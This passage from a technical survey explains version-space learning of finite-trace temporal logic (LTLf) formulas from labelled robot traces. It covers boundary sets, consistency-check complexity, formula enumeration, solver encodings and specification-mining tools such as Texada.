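All twelve rules accept 43 of these traces before the robot has seen anything. The first demonstration, {coffee}{office}, had no effect because it is one of those 43. Only an undetermined trace can narrow the version space. A determined trace's label either agrees with all the remaining rules or contradicts them all. If it contradicts them all, either a label is wrong or the class lacks the true rule.

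The middle column stays at zero until the first negative label, because demonstrations never remove "true" from G. A learner that has seen only demonstrations can classify runs as certainly acceptable or unknown, but never as unacceptable.

The textbook's own example has a similar pattern but doesn't involve time. A program learns which articles a user reads from four yes-or-no features: crime, academic, local and music. The rule must be a conjunction of these features or their negations. After five articles, two rules remain, "crime" and "crime and not local". They disagree only about local crime articles, which make up 4 of the 16 possible combinations. The program has seen 5 of the other 12 combinations and can predict the remaining 7.

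### An unrestricted class settles nothing new

These predictions depend on the hypothesis class at least as much as on the data. If the class contains every LTLf formula, the robot's labels no longer determine the answer for any other trace.

The reason is that LTLf can describe a single trace exactly. The formula "not X true" is true only at the last step, and De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate it as Last. With it, a formula can list what is true and false at each step and then require the trace to end. The trace {coffee}{office}, for example, is the only one that satisfies

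coffee ∧ not-office ∧ not-wet ∧ X(office ∧ not-coffee ∧ not-wet ∧ Last).

For S, the learner writes an exact description of each positive trace and joins these with "or" to get a formula that accepts exactly the positive traces. Every consistent formula must accept those traces, so this formula entails every consistent formula and is the only one in S, up to equivalence. For G, the learner writes an exact description of each negative trace, joins these with "or" and negates the result. The negated formula rejects exactly the negative traces, and every consistent formula entails it.

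For the robot, the formula in S accepts only {coffee}{office} and {coffee}{wet}{office}, and the formula in G rejects only {coffee}. The two formulas therefore disagree on every unlabeled trace, so all of those traces are undetermined. This includes {coffee}{office}{office}, in which the robot does its job and stays in the office for one more step. The three labels determine the classification of only three of the 584 short traces, compared with 394 when the same labels were used with the twelve rules.

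More data doesn't help, because each new label determines the answer only for its own trace. Voting among the consistent formulas doesn't help either. Because a formula can describe a trace exactly, any consistent formula can be changed to give the opposite answer on a single unlabelled trace and still be consistent. The 2⁵⁸¹ ways of classifying the 584 traces that agree with the three labels therefore form pairs that differ only on that trace, so exactly half of them accept it.

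Mitchell argued in 1980 that this is true of learning in general. A learner needs some reason beyond the examples to prefer one consistent rule to another before it can predict anything about unseen cases. Mitchell called such a reason a bias. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes two kinds. A language bias limits which rules are in the class, as the choice of twelve rules does. A preference bias leaves the class open and ranks the rules in it.

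A learner that searches all of LTLf for a smallest formula relies entirely on a preference bias. It makes definite predictions only because it ranks short formulas above long ones, and those predictions are only as reliable as that ranking. Keeping the version space also requires a bias, but the bias is in the choice of formula class, where a user can at least inspect it before any examples arrive.

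### Choosing what to leave out

One way to restrict the class is to limit which operators a formula may contain. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that a formula built from propositions with only F, "and" and "or", without negation, stays true if propositions are added to a trace's existing steps, or if extra steps are inserted anywhere after the first one. The class of these formulas is infinite, but it generalises. Once {coffee}{office} has a positive label, every consistent formula must also accept {coffee}{wet}{office}, so the robot's second demonstration would be redundant. However, no formula in the class can forbid anything, whether wet floors or entering the office too early.

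A limit on operators is not usually enough to bring the search to an end, though. Ten Cate and colleagues show that finitely many labelled traces can single out each formula in a fragment of LTL with at least one temporal operator only if the fragment leaves out U and either "and" or "or". Many fragments that meet both conditions still fail. The coffee robot's rules use both U and "and", and a few traces can tell them apart only because the class has twelve rules. A limit on size achieves the same for a much wider range of formulas, since only finitely many fit within it.

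Users don't have to keep the same limit throughout. Roy and Huang search a sequence of growing classes, by default starting with the smallest formulas, and add larger ones that fit the labels collected so far. Their learner is certain to identify the right formula only if one of the classes it searches contains that formula and it compares all the competing formulas.

Another option is to use richer labels, such as the schematic examples studied by ten Cate and colleagues, which are patterns that stand for a whole family of traces. Suppose somebody tells the robot that every run that never reaches the office is unacceptable. The pattern is any number of steps without office, and its label is negative. Even if the class is all of LTLf, the most general formula that fits this label is F office. This one statement labels infinitely many runs, but the person has to be right about all of them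 rather than just one.

A class of formulas can also be too narrow. The three formulas of size 2 that fit the robot's traces all accept the run {wet}{office}, so a learner restricted to formulas of size 2 or less would conclude that arriving without coffee is certainly acceptable. A learner using the twelve rules could not determine from the same traces whether this run is acceptable.

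## How large the set grows and when reasoning with it is tractable

The twelve rules kept the coffee robot's boundary sets small. Other classes can have larger boundary sets, even when their rules look just as simple, but a learner can often work from the labelled traces instead of S and G.

### Twenty bad runs and a million most general rules

In *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, Haussler (1989) recalls a 1988 result about rules that are plain conjunctions of conditions. For these rules, S never has more than one member, but G can grow exponentially with the number of examples. The same thing happens with temporal formulas.

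Suppose a robot patrols a building with 2m rooms. The proposition p1 is true when the robot is in room 1, p2 when it is in room 2, and so on. The task rule is a conjunction of some of the conditions F p1, ..., F p2m, so it lists rooms the robot must visit, in any order. The sample has one positive trace, in which the robot visits every room, and m negative traces. In the first negative trace the robot skips only rooms 1 and 2, in the second only rooms 3 and 4, and so on.

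A conjunction rejects the first negative trace only if it requires room 1 or room 2, because the robot visits all the other rooms. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so a conjunction fits the sample exactly when it requires at least one room from each pair. The most specific such conjunction requires all 2m rooms and is the only member of S. The most general ones, which make up G, require exactly one room from each pair. There are two choices for each of the m pairs, so G has 2ᵐ members, and each further negative trace of this kind doubles that number.

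With m = 20, the sample has 21 traces and 800 steps if the robot spends one step in each room. G has 1,048,576 members. The whole version space has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, because for each pair of rooms a rule can require the first, the second or both.

Keeping only the smallest consistent formulas still leaves exactly the million formulas in G. Each has 20 conditions and size 59, and no rule in the class with fewer conditions fits the data, because each condition rules out only one of the 20 bad runs. A learner that commits to one smallest formula has to choose among a million of the same size, and a learner that keeps all the ties has to store the full million.

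A version space this large can still be informative. All 3.5 billion rules reject any run that skips both rooms of some pair, which excludes 99.7 per cent of the 2⁴⁰ possible sets of visited rooms. But a learner that relies on G would need a million formulas to work this out.

### Classes with no most general formula

In some classes G doesn't exist at all. The rules "coffee within the first n steps" were an example, and they belong to an ordinary fragment of LTLf, the formulas that use only propositions, X and "or" (written ∨):

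coffee, coffee ∨ X coffee, coffee ∨ X coffee ∨ XX coffee, ...

All of these formulas fit the positive trace {coffee}, and adding negative traces doesn't end the chain. A formula with 100 X operators in front of "coffee" is false on every trace of 100 steps or fewer, because the step it refers to doesn't exist, so adding it to a rule as another alternative can't make the rule accept a negative trace that short. For any sample, we can always safely add an alternative that refers to a step past the end of the longest trace.

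A learner using boundary sets concludes that every consistent formula rejects a trace if every member of G rejects it. If G is empty, that condition holds trivially for every trace, so a program that overlooked this case would wrongly conclude that every consistent formula rejects every trace, including the good run {coffee}.

VanLehn and Ball (1987), in *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-Free Grammars*, faced a worse case. To study how people learn arithmetic procedures, they represented the procedures as context-free grammars, which are lists of rewriting rules that generate strings. They proved that S and G are both infinite for any finite sample. One reason is that every grammar has infinitely many equivalent variants. LTLf formulas do too (F coffee, F F coffee and so on), but a program can test them for equivalence and count all the variants as one. For context-free grammars,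 no algorithm can decide in general whether one grammar is more general than another. The second reason applies to G and resembles the chain above, because a grammar can always be extended to generate one more string from outside the sample.

VanLehn and Ball's remedy was to keep only "reduced" grammars, which become inconsistent with the sample if any rule is removed. Once they also exclude a few degenerate kinds of rule, only finitely many grammars remain. In the fragment with X and "or", the same idea would leave only the formula "coffee", since every longer formula that fits {coffee} contains an alternative it doesn't need.

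However, a new positive example can enlarge the set of reduced grammars, so the learner can no longer conclude from S = G that learning is finished. Restricting the set to reduced formulas would also work poorly for the coffee robot. F office alone fits the robot's three traces, so F office ∧ F coffee and F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) each contain an unnecessary condition. Only F office would remain, and the learner would lose the two stricter rules that were the reason for keeping a version space.

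A size bound is a simpler remedy. It leaves finitely many formulas, so every chain ends and both boundaries exist again. But the bound then determines where the chain stops. Take formulas of at most seven nodes that use only "coffee", X and "or". For the positive trace {coffee}, G has three members:

- coffee ∨ X(coffee ∨ X coffee), which requires coffee at one of the first three steps
- coffee ∨ XXX coffee, which requires it at the first or fourth step
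- coffee ∨ XXXX coffee, which requires it at the first or fifth step.

The last two are implausible rules for a robot. They are in G because they are the most general formulas of their kind with at most seven nodes. With a larger bound, other formulas would replace them.

### Working from the labelled traces

For the patrol robot, the 20 negative traces describe G far more briefly than a list of its million members. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, proposed keeping S but storing the negative examples in place of G. A formula is then consistent if some member of S entails it and it rejects every stored trace. For the patrol robot, this means storing 20 traces and one formula of size 119. Hirsh's method takes polynomial time in the amount of data, even in the worst case, for a family of languages that includes Haussler's conjunctions. VanLehn and Ball had earlier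 replaced S instead. Their S contained only grammars that reproduced the positive strings, so they stored the strings and updated only G.

Five years after Hirsh's proposal, Hirsh et al. dropped both boundaries and kept only the sample. Their method relies on the consistency problem, which is to decide whether any formula in the hypothesis class fits a given sample. A program that can solve this problem can also determine how the whole version space classifies a new trace w:

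Every formula in the version space accepts a trace w if and only if no formula in the class fits the sample with w added as a negative trace.

The proof is short. The formulas that fit the enlarged sample are exactly the members of the version space that reject w. If there are none, every member accepts w, and if there is one, that member rejects it. By the same argument, every member rejects w if and only if nothing fits after the learner adds w as a positive trace. The only assumption is that the version space isn't empty to begin with. Two consistency checks therefore replace both boundary sets:

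| Does any formula fit with w as a positive trace? | Does any fit with w as a negative trace? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Every remaining formula accepts w. |
| no | yes | Every remaining formula rejects w. |
| yes | yes | w is undetermined. |
| no | no | The version space was already empty. |

In the coffee robot example, the label of the run {wet}{office} is undetermined, because F office fits the data if the label is positive and F office ∧ F coffee fits if it is negative. None of the twelve rules fits the data if {wet}{coffee}{office} is labeled negative, so all the remaining rules accept that run.

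Other operations also become simple. Two learners can combine their version spaces by pooling their traces. A learner can retract a label by deleting its trace, which would be impossible if it had kept only S and G. One version space lies inside another exactly when every formula in the first correctly classifies each trace in the second learner's sample, so checking this takes one test per trace.

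Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, state the general result that a program can reason efficiently with a version space exactly when it can solve the consistency problem efficiently, regardless of the size of S and G. The test above gives one direction. The other holds because a learner must be able to detect that its version space is empty, which is the consistency problem.

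The equivalence does not extend to counting. A majority vote requires counting the consistent formulas that accept a trace, which can be hard even when consistency is easy to check. If the skipped pairs in the patrol example overlap, counting the consistent conjunctions amounts to counting the vertex covers of a graph. That problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of any propositional formula.

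Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Nalbantov, in *Unanimous Voting using Support Vector Machines*, used the two checks on ordinary numerical data, where each hypothesis is a plane that separates two classes. Their program classifies a case only if all the consistent planes agree. On seven standard data sets, it classified 41 to 85 per cent of the cases, depending on the data and settings, all of them correctly.

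The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Smirnov and colleagues tested the program on each case by using all the others as the sample. If the program can find a plane that fits the complete data set, then putting the case back with its true label always leaves at least one plane that fits, so the program can never give the wrong answer. The experiment shows how often the consistent planes agree, but not how often they would be wrong about cases outside the data set, which depends on whether the class contains the true rule.

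### All of LTLf

If the class contains every LTLf formula, the consistency problem is trivial, because a program only has to check whether any trace carries both labels. Reasoning with this version space is tractable, but the learner gains no information from it because every unlabelled trace stays undetermined.

Slightly less expressive classes don't determine many more traces. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, prove that if a formula without negation accepts a trace, it also accepts that trace with the last step repeated any number of times. Their argument still works if "not" applies only to propositions, as in all the coffee robot's rules. Every consistent formula in this class accepts {coffee}{office}{office}, in which the robot stays in the office for one more step. That trace was undetermined with all of LTLf. It is the only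 one of the 584 traces of up to three steps that becomes determined, which raises the number of determined traces from three to four.

### Conjunctions from a fixed list

The consistency problem is also easy for conjunctions of conditions from a fixed list, and here the answers are useful. In 1986 Haussler described a two-step algorithm for conjunctions without temporal operators. It works for temporal conditions too, given a program that checks a formula against a trace.

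1. Keep every condition on the list that all the positive traces satisfy, and join these conditions with "and".
2. Check the resulting formula on each negative trace. If it rejects them all, it fits the sample. If it accepts one, no conjunction fits.

The second step is correct because any conjunction that accepts all the positive traces uses only conditions that step 1 kept. Such a conjunction therefore accepts every trace that the formula from step 1 accepts, including the negative trace.

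For the patrol robot, this takes at most 840 checks of one condition on one trace (40 conditions and 21 traces). Suppose a new run skips rooms 1, 2 and 3. If the learner adds it as a positive trace, step 1 keeps only F p4 to F p40. The conjunction of these accepts the first bad run, which skipped only rooms 1 and 2, so no rule fits the data with the new run labeled positive. All 3.5 billion consistent rules therefore reject the new run, and the learner can establish this without listing any member of G.

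With 40 propositions, the three kinds of condition that Shah and colleagues use give 40 things to avoid, 40 to reach and 1,560 orderings, or 1,640 conditions in total. These can form 2¹⁶⁴⁰ conjunctions, but a consistency check on 21 traces takes at most 34,440 evaluations, one for each condition on each trace.

The list of formulas has to be short enough to go through one by one. If a rule can say that several things happen at the same moment, as in F(coffee ∧ office), and any set of propositions may stand inside the brackets, then n propositions give 2ⁿ such formulas. Haussler's 1989 paper covers a similar case, where each example is a scene with two objects and a rule describes objects that the scene must contain. Both S and G can then grow exponentially, and the consistency problem is NP-complete. This means a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no polynomial-time algorithm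 can always find one unless P = NP.

The same difficulty arises for formulas with one F around a conjunction, even on two-step traces. Suppose there are m pairs of propositions, a1 and b1 through am and bm, and each pair i has a positive trace whose first step lists every proposition except ai and whose second step lists every proposition except bi. A formula of this kind accepts the trace only if it leaves out ai or bi. The most specific formulas leave out exactly one proposition from each pair, so S has 2ᵐ members after only m demonstrations.

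Negative traces can then encode any SAT problem. Here ai means "variable i is true" and bi means "variable i is false". The clause "variable 1 is true or variable 2 is false" becomes a one-step negative trace that lists everything except a1 and b2, so a formula must contain a1 or b2 to reject it. A consistent formula therefore exists exactly when some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. A polynomial-time algorithm for this consistency problem would solve every SAT problem in polynomial time.

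### Adding a limit on size

The limit that gave infinite classes finite boundaries can also make an easy class hard. In a version of the patrol example with four rooms, the robot skips rooms 1, 2 and 3 in one bad run, rooms 2 and 4 in another, and rooms 1 and 4 in a third. A consistent rule must require at least one room from each of these sets. No room belongs to all three, so one condition isn't enough, but F p1 ∧ F p4 fits. This is easy to see with four rooms, but in general, finding the smallest set of rooms that includes at least one from each skipped set is the hitting set problem. Deciding whether there is such a set with at most k rooms is NP-complete.

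Haussler used an equivalent problem, set cover, to show that finding a consistent conjunction with the fewest conditions is NP-hard. He also gave a fast approximation, in which the learner repeatedly adds the condition that rejects the largest number of remaining negative traces. If the true rule has p conditions and there are m negative traces, the resulting conjunction has at most about p ln m + 1 conditions.

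Mascle and colleagues extend the analysis to fragments of LTL on finite traces. Their consistency problem is whether any formula with at most k nodes fits the sample. They consider all 32 sets of operators from F, G, X, "and" and "or", without negation or until, on traces where exactly one proposition is true at each step. The problem is NP-complete for 19 of these sets, even with only two or three propositions. It can be solved in polynomial time for the other 13, but formulas built from those sets can express very little. Eight of the 13 have neither "and" nor "or", three have no temporal operator, and the remaining two are G with "and" and F with "or". If the number of propositions may grow with the input, the problem is also NP-complete for F with "or".

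For formulas built from F and "and" with an unlimited number of propositions, Mascle and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest size, for any ε > 0, unless P = NP. Here n is the number of negative traces. Haussler's greedy method for conjunctions, whose guarantee also grows with ln n, is therefore close to the best possible in polynomial time.

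Bordais, Neider and Roy, in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, include negation, until and every other common binary operator, and work with infinite runs. They find that the problem is NP-complete if formulas may use even one binary operator without limit, whichever other operators are available. This includes G with "and", which was easy in the other setting, because steps here can list several propositions at once. For "and", their proof uses only runs that repeat a single step forever, so the difficulty comes from choosing among the propositions rather than from time.

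Committing to a smallest formula doesn't avoid this computation, since finding one also solves the size-bounded consistency problem. Keeping the version space has the same worst case but requires more searches, up to two for each run the learner classifies. Committing to any consistent formula, not necessarily a smallest one, can take much less computation. With a fixed list of conditions, Haussler's two steps return a consistent formula in polynomial time.

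NP-completeness also describes the case where the size limit grows with the data. The simplest algorithm in Mascle and colleagues tries every formula in order of size. If the limit is fixed, its running time grows only in proportion to the number and length of the traces. The obstacle is the number of formulas. With three propositions, their upper bound is 32ᵏ, where k is the formula's size in nodes, so each extra node can multiply the work by up to 32.

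### Limiting the number of binary operators

Limiting the operators in a formula can also keep the problem tractable. In 2025 Bordais and colleagues showed that size-bounded LTL learning takes polynomial time if formulas may use at most a fixed number of logical connectives, such as "and" and "or", and no binary temporal operators, such as U. The memory needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the input.

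Long chains of unary operators simplify. F F φ means the same as F φ, and an X inside an F can move to the front. On infinite runs, every formula without binary operators is equivalent to zero or more X operators, followed by F, G, F G, G F or nothing, and then a proposition or its negation. Finite traces allow fewer possibilities, because F G and G F mean the same and G X φ is always false. With three propositions, and negation allowed only directly in front of a proposition, 19,680 formulas of up to eight nodes have no binary operators. They have at most 169 different meanings, one of which is "false", so a program can check every one.

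Each additional connective the user allows increases the number of formulas to check. For a fixed limit on connectives, this number is polynomial in the size bound and the number of propositions, but it can be exponential in the limit. The method therefore suits rules with one or two connectives better than rules with ten. The rule F office ∧ F coffee, for example, needs only one.

The coffee robot's ordering condition falls outside the fragment because it uses U, but a user can add it by extending the traces. A program finds the steps where (not-office U coffee) is true and marks them with a new proposition, which the learner can then use like any other. With 40 propositions, adding every ordering of this form creates 1,560 new ones, and the problem stays polynomial.

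## Building the set by listing formulas or with a solver

If a hypothesis class has no structure to exploit, a program can still list every formula up to a size limit and keep those that fit the data. Roy and Huang build the version space this way. They also wrote a version of their learner that uses a SAT solver instead of the list, and ran both versions on the same tasks.

### Listing formulas from the smallest up

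Their hypothesis class has two limits. One is on size. The other is on temporal depth, the largest number of temporal operators on any path from the root of the syntax tree to a leaf. The formula G(coffee → F office), where → means "implies", has size 5 and depth 2. The listing procedure has five steps:

1. Start with the formulas of size 1, which are the propositions and their negations.
2. Build the formulas of size k from smaller ones. Put X, F or G in front of a formula of size k − 1, or use U, "and", "or" or → to join two formulas whose sizes add up to k − 1.
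3. Discard any new formula that has a form known to be redundant on every trace.
4. Test the others on the sample, and add those that fit to the version space.
5. After each new label, test every formula in the version space on the new trace and delete the ones that misclassify it.

Step 3 removes formulas such as F F office, which means the same as F office, and G coffee ∧ G office, which means the same as G(coffee ∧ office) but has one more node. It also removes any formula that joins a proposition to itself or to its own negation, such as coffee ∧ coffee. These simplifications hold on every possible trace, so the learner loses no distinct rule except perhaps the constants "true" and "false".

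For the coffee robot's three traces, the first three sizes are small enough to do by hand:

| Size | Formulas built | Left after step 3 | Fit the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 198 | 138 | 13 |

The 16 formulas that fit include F office, X F office and (not-wet U not-coffee). If the robot now makes the run {office}{coffee} and the user labels it negative, step 5 deletes six of them, including F office. The intended rule, F office ∧ (not-office U coffee), is not among the remaining ten. It has six nodes, so the program has to continue to size 6, by which point step 2 could have built as many as 160,872 formulas.

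Step 3 misses some duplicates. For example, X F office and F X office mean the same thing on finite traces, but neither form is on the list of redundant forms. With such duplicates, the 16 formulas have only 11 different meanings. The duplicates take up memory but don't change which runs the whole set accepts or rejects.

Roy and Huang's program stores all formulas below the maximum size, including those that don't fit the data, because it may need them to build larger formulas that do. For example, F coffee accepts the negative trace {coffee}, so it isn't in the version space, but the program needs it to build F office ∧ F coffee, which is in the version space. Labels therefore shrink the version space but do little to reduce the time and memory needed to build it.

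The number of formulas rises quickly with the size limit. With three propositions, the seven operators in step 2 give 17.7 million formulas of up to eight nodes if the program discards nothing and ignores depth. With Roy and Huang's depth limits and simplifications, it generated at most 5.1 million. Going from three propositions to ten raises the number of formulas of up to six nodes from 160,872 to about 4.6 million, again if the program discards nothing.

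Testing each formula can take very little computation. Valizadeh and colleagues store a formula's truth values along a trace as the bits of one machine word. The program applies X by shifting the word one place to the left, and "not" by flipping the bits. It applies F by combining the word with shifted copies. On {coffee}{wet}{office}, the row for "office" is 001. Combining this row with a copy shifted by one place gives 011, and combining that with a copy of itself shifted by two places gives 111, the row for F office. The distance doubles each time, so six shifts are enough for a trace of 63 steps. A program that keeps the version space could use the same method. Each new trace of up to 63 steps would then add eight bytes per formula, or about 41 MB for 5.1 million formulas.

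### Merging formulas that behave alike

The fastest single-formula learners also list formulas from smallest to largest, but they save memory by merging observationally equivalent formulas, which have the same truth values throughout the sample. A program that keeps the version space must not merge them.

The shortcut is harmless when one formula is enough, because the truth values of a larger formula depend only on those of its parts, so replacing one part with another that has the same values can't change whether the whole formula fits. But the coffee robot's sample shows what the learner loses. In this table, 1 means true and 0 means false, with one digit per step:

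| Formula | {coffee}{office} | {coffee}{wet}{office} | {coffee} |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| F coffee | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| not-office U coffee | 10 | 100 | 1 |

The three rows are identical because the robot picks up coffee at the first step of every trace and never again. A program that merges them keeps "coffee", the smallest, and discards the other two. It never builds F office ∧ F coffee or F office ∧ (not-office U coffee), although both fit the sample. Instead it builds a formula such as F office ∧ coffee, which requires the robot to pick up coffee at the first step.

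Suppose the robot next makes the run {wet}{coffee}{office}, and the user labels it positive. Both of the missing rules accept this run, but F office ∧ coffee rejects it. The user's rule is no longer on the list, and filtering can't bring it back. The program would have to start again from size 1 with all four traces.

Bolt, the learner of Bathie and colleagues, merges even more formulas when it switches from listing them to combining them with "and" and "or", because it then compares only their values at the first step of each trace. On 780 test tasks, this divided the number of formulas by 3.54 on average, and by up to 48. Merging this way would reduce a version space to a single formula, since every consistent formula is true at the first step of each positive trace and false at the first step of each negative one.

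Bathie and colleagues note that merging becomes less common as the sample grows, since formulas then have more chances to differ. The losses are therefore worst with few traces, when a learner has most reason to keep several formulas. A program that must update its version space can safely merge only formulas equivalent on all traces. It can also group formulas that behave alike on the sample, as long as it keeps every member of each group.

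### Template miners

Some older tools returned a set of formulas instead of one. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, by Lemieux and Beschastnikh, describes Texada, a 2015 tool for logs of software runs. The user gives Texada a template, which is a temporal formula with variables in place of propositions. Texada replaces the variables with events from the log in every possible way, by default using different events for different variables. It drops a formula as soon as a trace violates it, and returns all the formulas that hold on every trace.

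Their first example is a log of four runs of a queue, a data structure that programs add items to and remove items from. The template is "x always precedes y", which is also true if y never happens. The log contains four kinds of event, so filling in x and y with two different kinds gives 12 formulas, and four of them hold. Three of these put creating the queue before each of the other operations, and the fourth puts adding an item before removing one, which is how a queue should work.

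Texada comes with 67 templates, and users can write their own. Checking every instance of a template is feasible because the template fixes the shape of the formula. With 980 kinds of event, a template with two variables has 959,420 instances, far fewer than the number of formulas of similar size. Texada took 59 seconds to mine an earlier tool's templates on a log with 980 kinds of event and twenty traces of 10,000 events each.

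Users still have to separate the useful formulas from the trivial ones. Lemieux and Beschastnikh also ran Texada on a program in which five simulated philosophers share chopsticks with their neighbours. For the template "whenever x is true, y is false", with x set to "philosopher 2 is eating", Texada returned four formulas. Two mean that neither neighbour eats at the same time, which is the property the program is meant to guarantee. The other two mean that philosopher 2 isn't hungry or thinking while eating, which is true by definition.

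In another log, which recorded calls to a stack, every call that added an item came after a call that removed one. That is a strange way to use a stack, and it may reflect the test program more than any rule. Surprises like this can still be useful. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025) reviewed 110 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* and note that engineers use mined formulas to discover behaviour caused by design errors or malicious code.

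Texada's output is only part of a version space because the tool has no negative examples. On the coffee robot's two good runs, the template "x always precedes y" gives "coffee precedes office" and "coffee precedes wet". Both formulas also accept the bad run {coffee}, so neither fits the full sample. The second formula probably holds by accident, since only one of the good runs crossed a wet patch.

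Texada's output is more useful as a list of conditions. The formulas it returns, joined with "and", form the most specific conjunction of template instances that fits the demonstrations. Finding this conjunction is the first of Haussler's two steps for conjunctions. The second is to check it against the negative traces, which users would have to do themselves.

### Keeping constraints in place of a list

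Instead of storing formulas, a program can store the constraints that define them. The solver encoding described earlier has a solution for every formula of a given size that fits the sample. Neider and Gavran stop at the first solution, but a program can continue:

1. Ask the solver for a solution, and convert it into a formula.
2. Add a blocking clause, which is a constraint that rules out this solution.
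3. Repeat until the solver proves that no solutions remain, then move on to the next size.

For F office, the blocking clause requires that node 1 is not labelled "office", or node 2 is not labelled F, or node 1 is not the child of node 2. The clause doesn't involve truth values, so it remains correct when the sample grows. To add a labelled trace, the program adds constraints that define the truth values along the trace and require the root to have the right value at the first step. Formulas that misclassify the trace are then no longer solutions, so the program doesn't have to delete anything.

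Roy and Huang's solver version searches for one rival to its current formula at a time, rather than listing the whole version space in advance. If some trace separates the two formulas, the learner queries that trace's label, which adds a constraint that rules out at least one of them. The program needs blocking clauses only for rivals equivalent to the current formula.

The solver can also check whether all the remaining formulas agree about a new trace, using the add-a-label test described earlier. If the program already has one consistent formula, it needs only one search. It temporarily adds the trace with the opposite of the label that formula gives it, then looks for a formula that fits. If it finds one, it can show the user two formulas that disagree about the trace.

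As before, the answer depends on the size limit. Every formula with at most three nodes that fits the robot's sample accepts {wet}{office}, the run without coffee. If the limit is four nodes, the solver can return coffee ∧ F office, which fits the sample and rejects that run.

Many solvers let a program save a checkpoint, add constraints and later remove them, so the program can add the temporary label without starting over. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) uses this feature for rules of the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". Its program, GR1MINE, encodes the possible parts of such a rule once and changes only the constraints on how the parts fit together. The solver reuses what it learned from one failed attempt to speed up the next. GR1MINE returns the first solution it finds, but the same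 technique suits a program that tests many new traces against one sample.

Constraints also make it easy to restrict the class of formulas. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, which lets users put conditions on the formula. In one example, two processes share a resource, and every run starts with process 0 at its first instruction. The formula "process 0 is at its first instruction" therefore fits all the good runs but doesn't describe how the processes share the resource. The user can instead ask for a formula of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators, that mentions use of the resource as often as possible. ATLAS then finds the rule that the two processes never use the resource at the same time.

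A smaller class of formulas doesn't always make the search faster, though. Kouteili and colleagues ran GR1MINE and ATLAS on 60 tasks, with a three-minute limit on each. ATLAS solved 33 when it could return any LTL formula, but only 22 when it had to follow a fixed template. GR1MINE, which builds the template into its search, solved all 60.

### One formula with many encodings

Each blocking clause removes only one solution, but the same formula usually has several. The encoding requires each child in the syntax tree to have a lower number than its parent, and more than one numbering usually satisfies this. In F office ∧ F coffee, the root must be node 5. The two nodes of F office can have any two of the other four numbers, with "office" getting the lower one, and the nodes of F coffee get the other two. This gives six solutions for one formula.

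In general, a tree with n nodes has n! numberings of this kind divided by the product of the sizes of all its subtrees, including the whole tree. For the three of the robot's twelve rules that fit the sample, this gives:

| Rule | Nodes | Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| F office | 2 | 1 |
| F office ∧ F coffee | 5 | 6 |
| F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) | 6 | 20 |

A program that counts solutions instead of formulas would therefore give these three rules 27 votes in total, 26 of them for the two rules that require coffee. This imbalance comes only from the numbering, although it would look like strong evidence against F office.

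Neider and Gavran's encoding can also produce duplicates because it gives a right child to F, G and X, which use only the left one. The solver can change the right child without changing the formula, so the blocking clauses should leave it out.

One remedy is to add constraints that allow only one numbering per tree, such as numbering the nodes from left to right. Another is to fix the formula's shape first. Neider and Roy describe a learner by Riener that prepares the possible shapes in advance and uses a solver to choose the labels. Riener wanted to speed up the search for one formula, but this approach also removes duplicate numberings if each shape appears once with fixed numbers.

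### Other ways to store the set

Answer-set programming, decision diagrams and version-space algebra can all represent large sets compactly, but little work applies them to version spaces of temporal formulas. Neider and Roy's comparison of LTL learners has one entry that uses answer-set programming and none that use the other two.

In answer-set programming, the user writes logical rules, and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Neider and Roy report that Ielo and colleagues expressed LTL learning in this form and used the solvers CLINGO and ILASP to look for a smallest formula. CLINGO can also list all solutions, so a similar program could in principle produce the version space, though it too would need to avoid duplicate encodings.

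A decision diagram is a graph that represents all the solutions of a propositional formula. Once a program has built one, it can count the solutions quickly, which would help with majority votes. However, the graph can be exponentially large, and the program would count encodings instead of temporal formulas unless the constraints allowed only one encoding per formula.

Version-space algebra, a technique from program synthesis, stores groups of programs and records how to combine them. Doing the same with formulas would keep most of the savings from merging without the losses. For the robot, one group could contain coffee, F coffee and (not-office U coffee), the three formulas in the earlier table that behave alike on the sample. A second could contain F office and F not-coffee, which also behave alike. A single entry, "any member of the first group and any member of the second", then stands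 for six conjunctions, all of which fit.

When a new trace arrives, the program splits any group whose members now differ. On the trace {office}{coffee}, F coffee is true at the first step, and the other two members of its group are false. The entry becomes two, one for the two conjunctions that contain F coffee and one for the other four. If the user labels the trace negative, the program deletes the first entry and keeps the second, which still includes the intended rule.

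Another option is to store only a few candidates. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar do this in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*. Their method starts from one example trace and a description in words, then shows the user a few further behaviours to judge. Roy and Huang point out that it computes its candidates once, with a solver, and doesn't add to them later. The user then has few formulas to choose between, but if the right one isn't among them, the user's answers can't recover it.

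### What the two methods cost

Roy and Huang compared the list and the solver on 20 known formulas over three propositions. A simulated user labelled ten random traces and then any further traces the learner submitted. The size limit was usually one more than the true formula's size. The times below are averages for whole learning runs on an Apple M4 Pro computer with 24 GB of memory, and include about 0.7 seconds of start-up.

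| Size of true formula | Size limit | List: time | List: memory | Solver: time | Solver: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.83 s | 281 MB | 0.89 s | 315 MB |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 s | 281 MB | 0.98 s | 316 MB |
| 5 | 6 | 0.87 s | 290 MB | 1.63 s | 356 MB |
| 6 | 7 | 1.81 s | 350 MB | 3.03 s | 415 MB |
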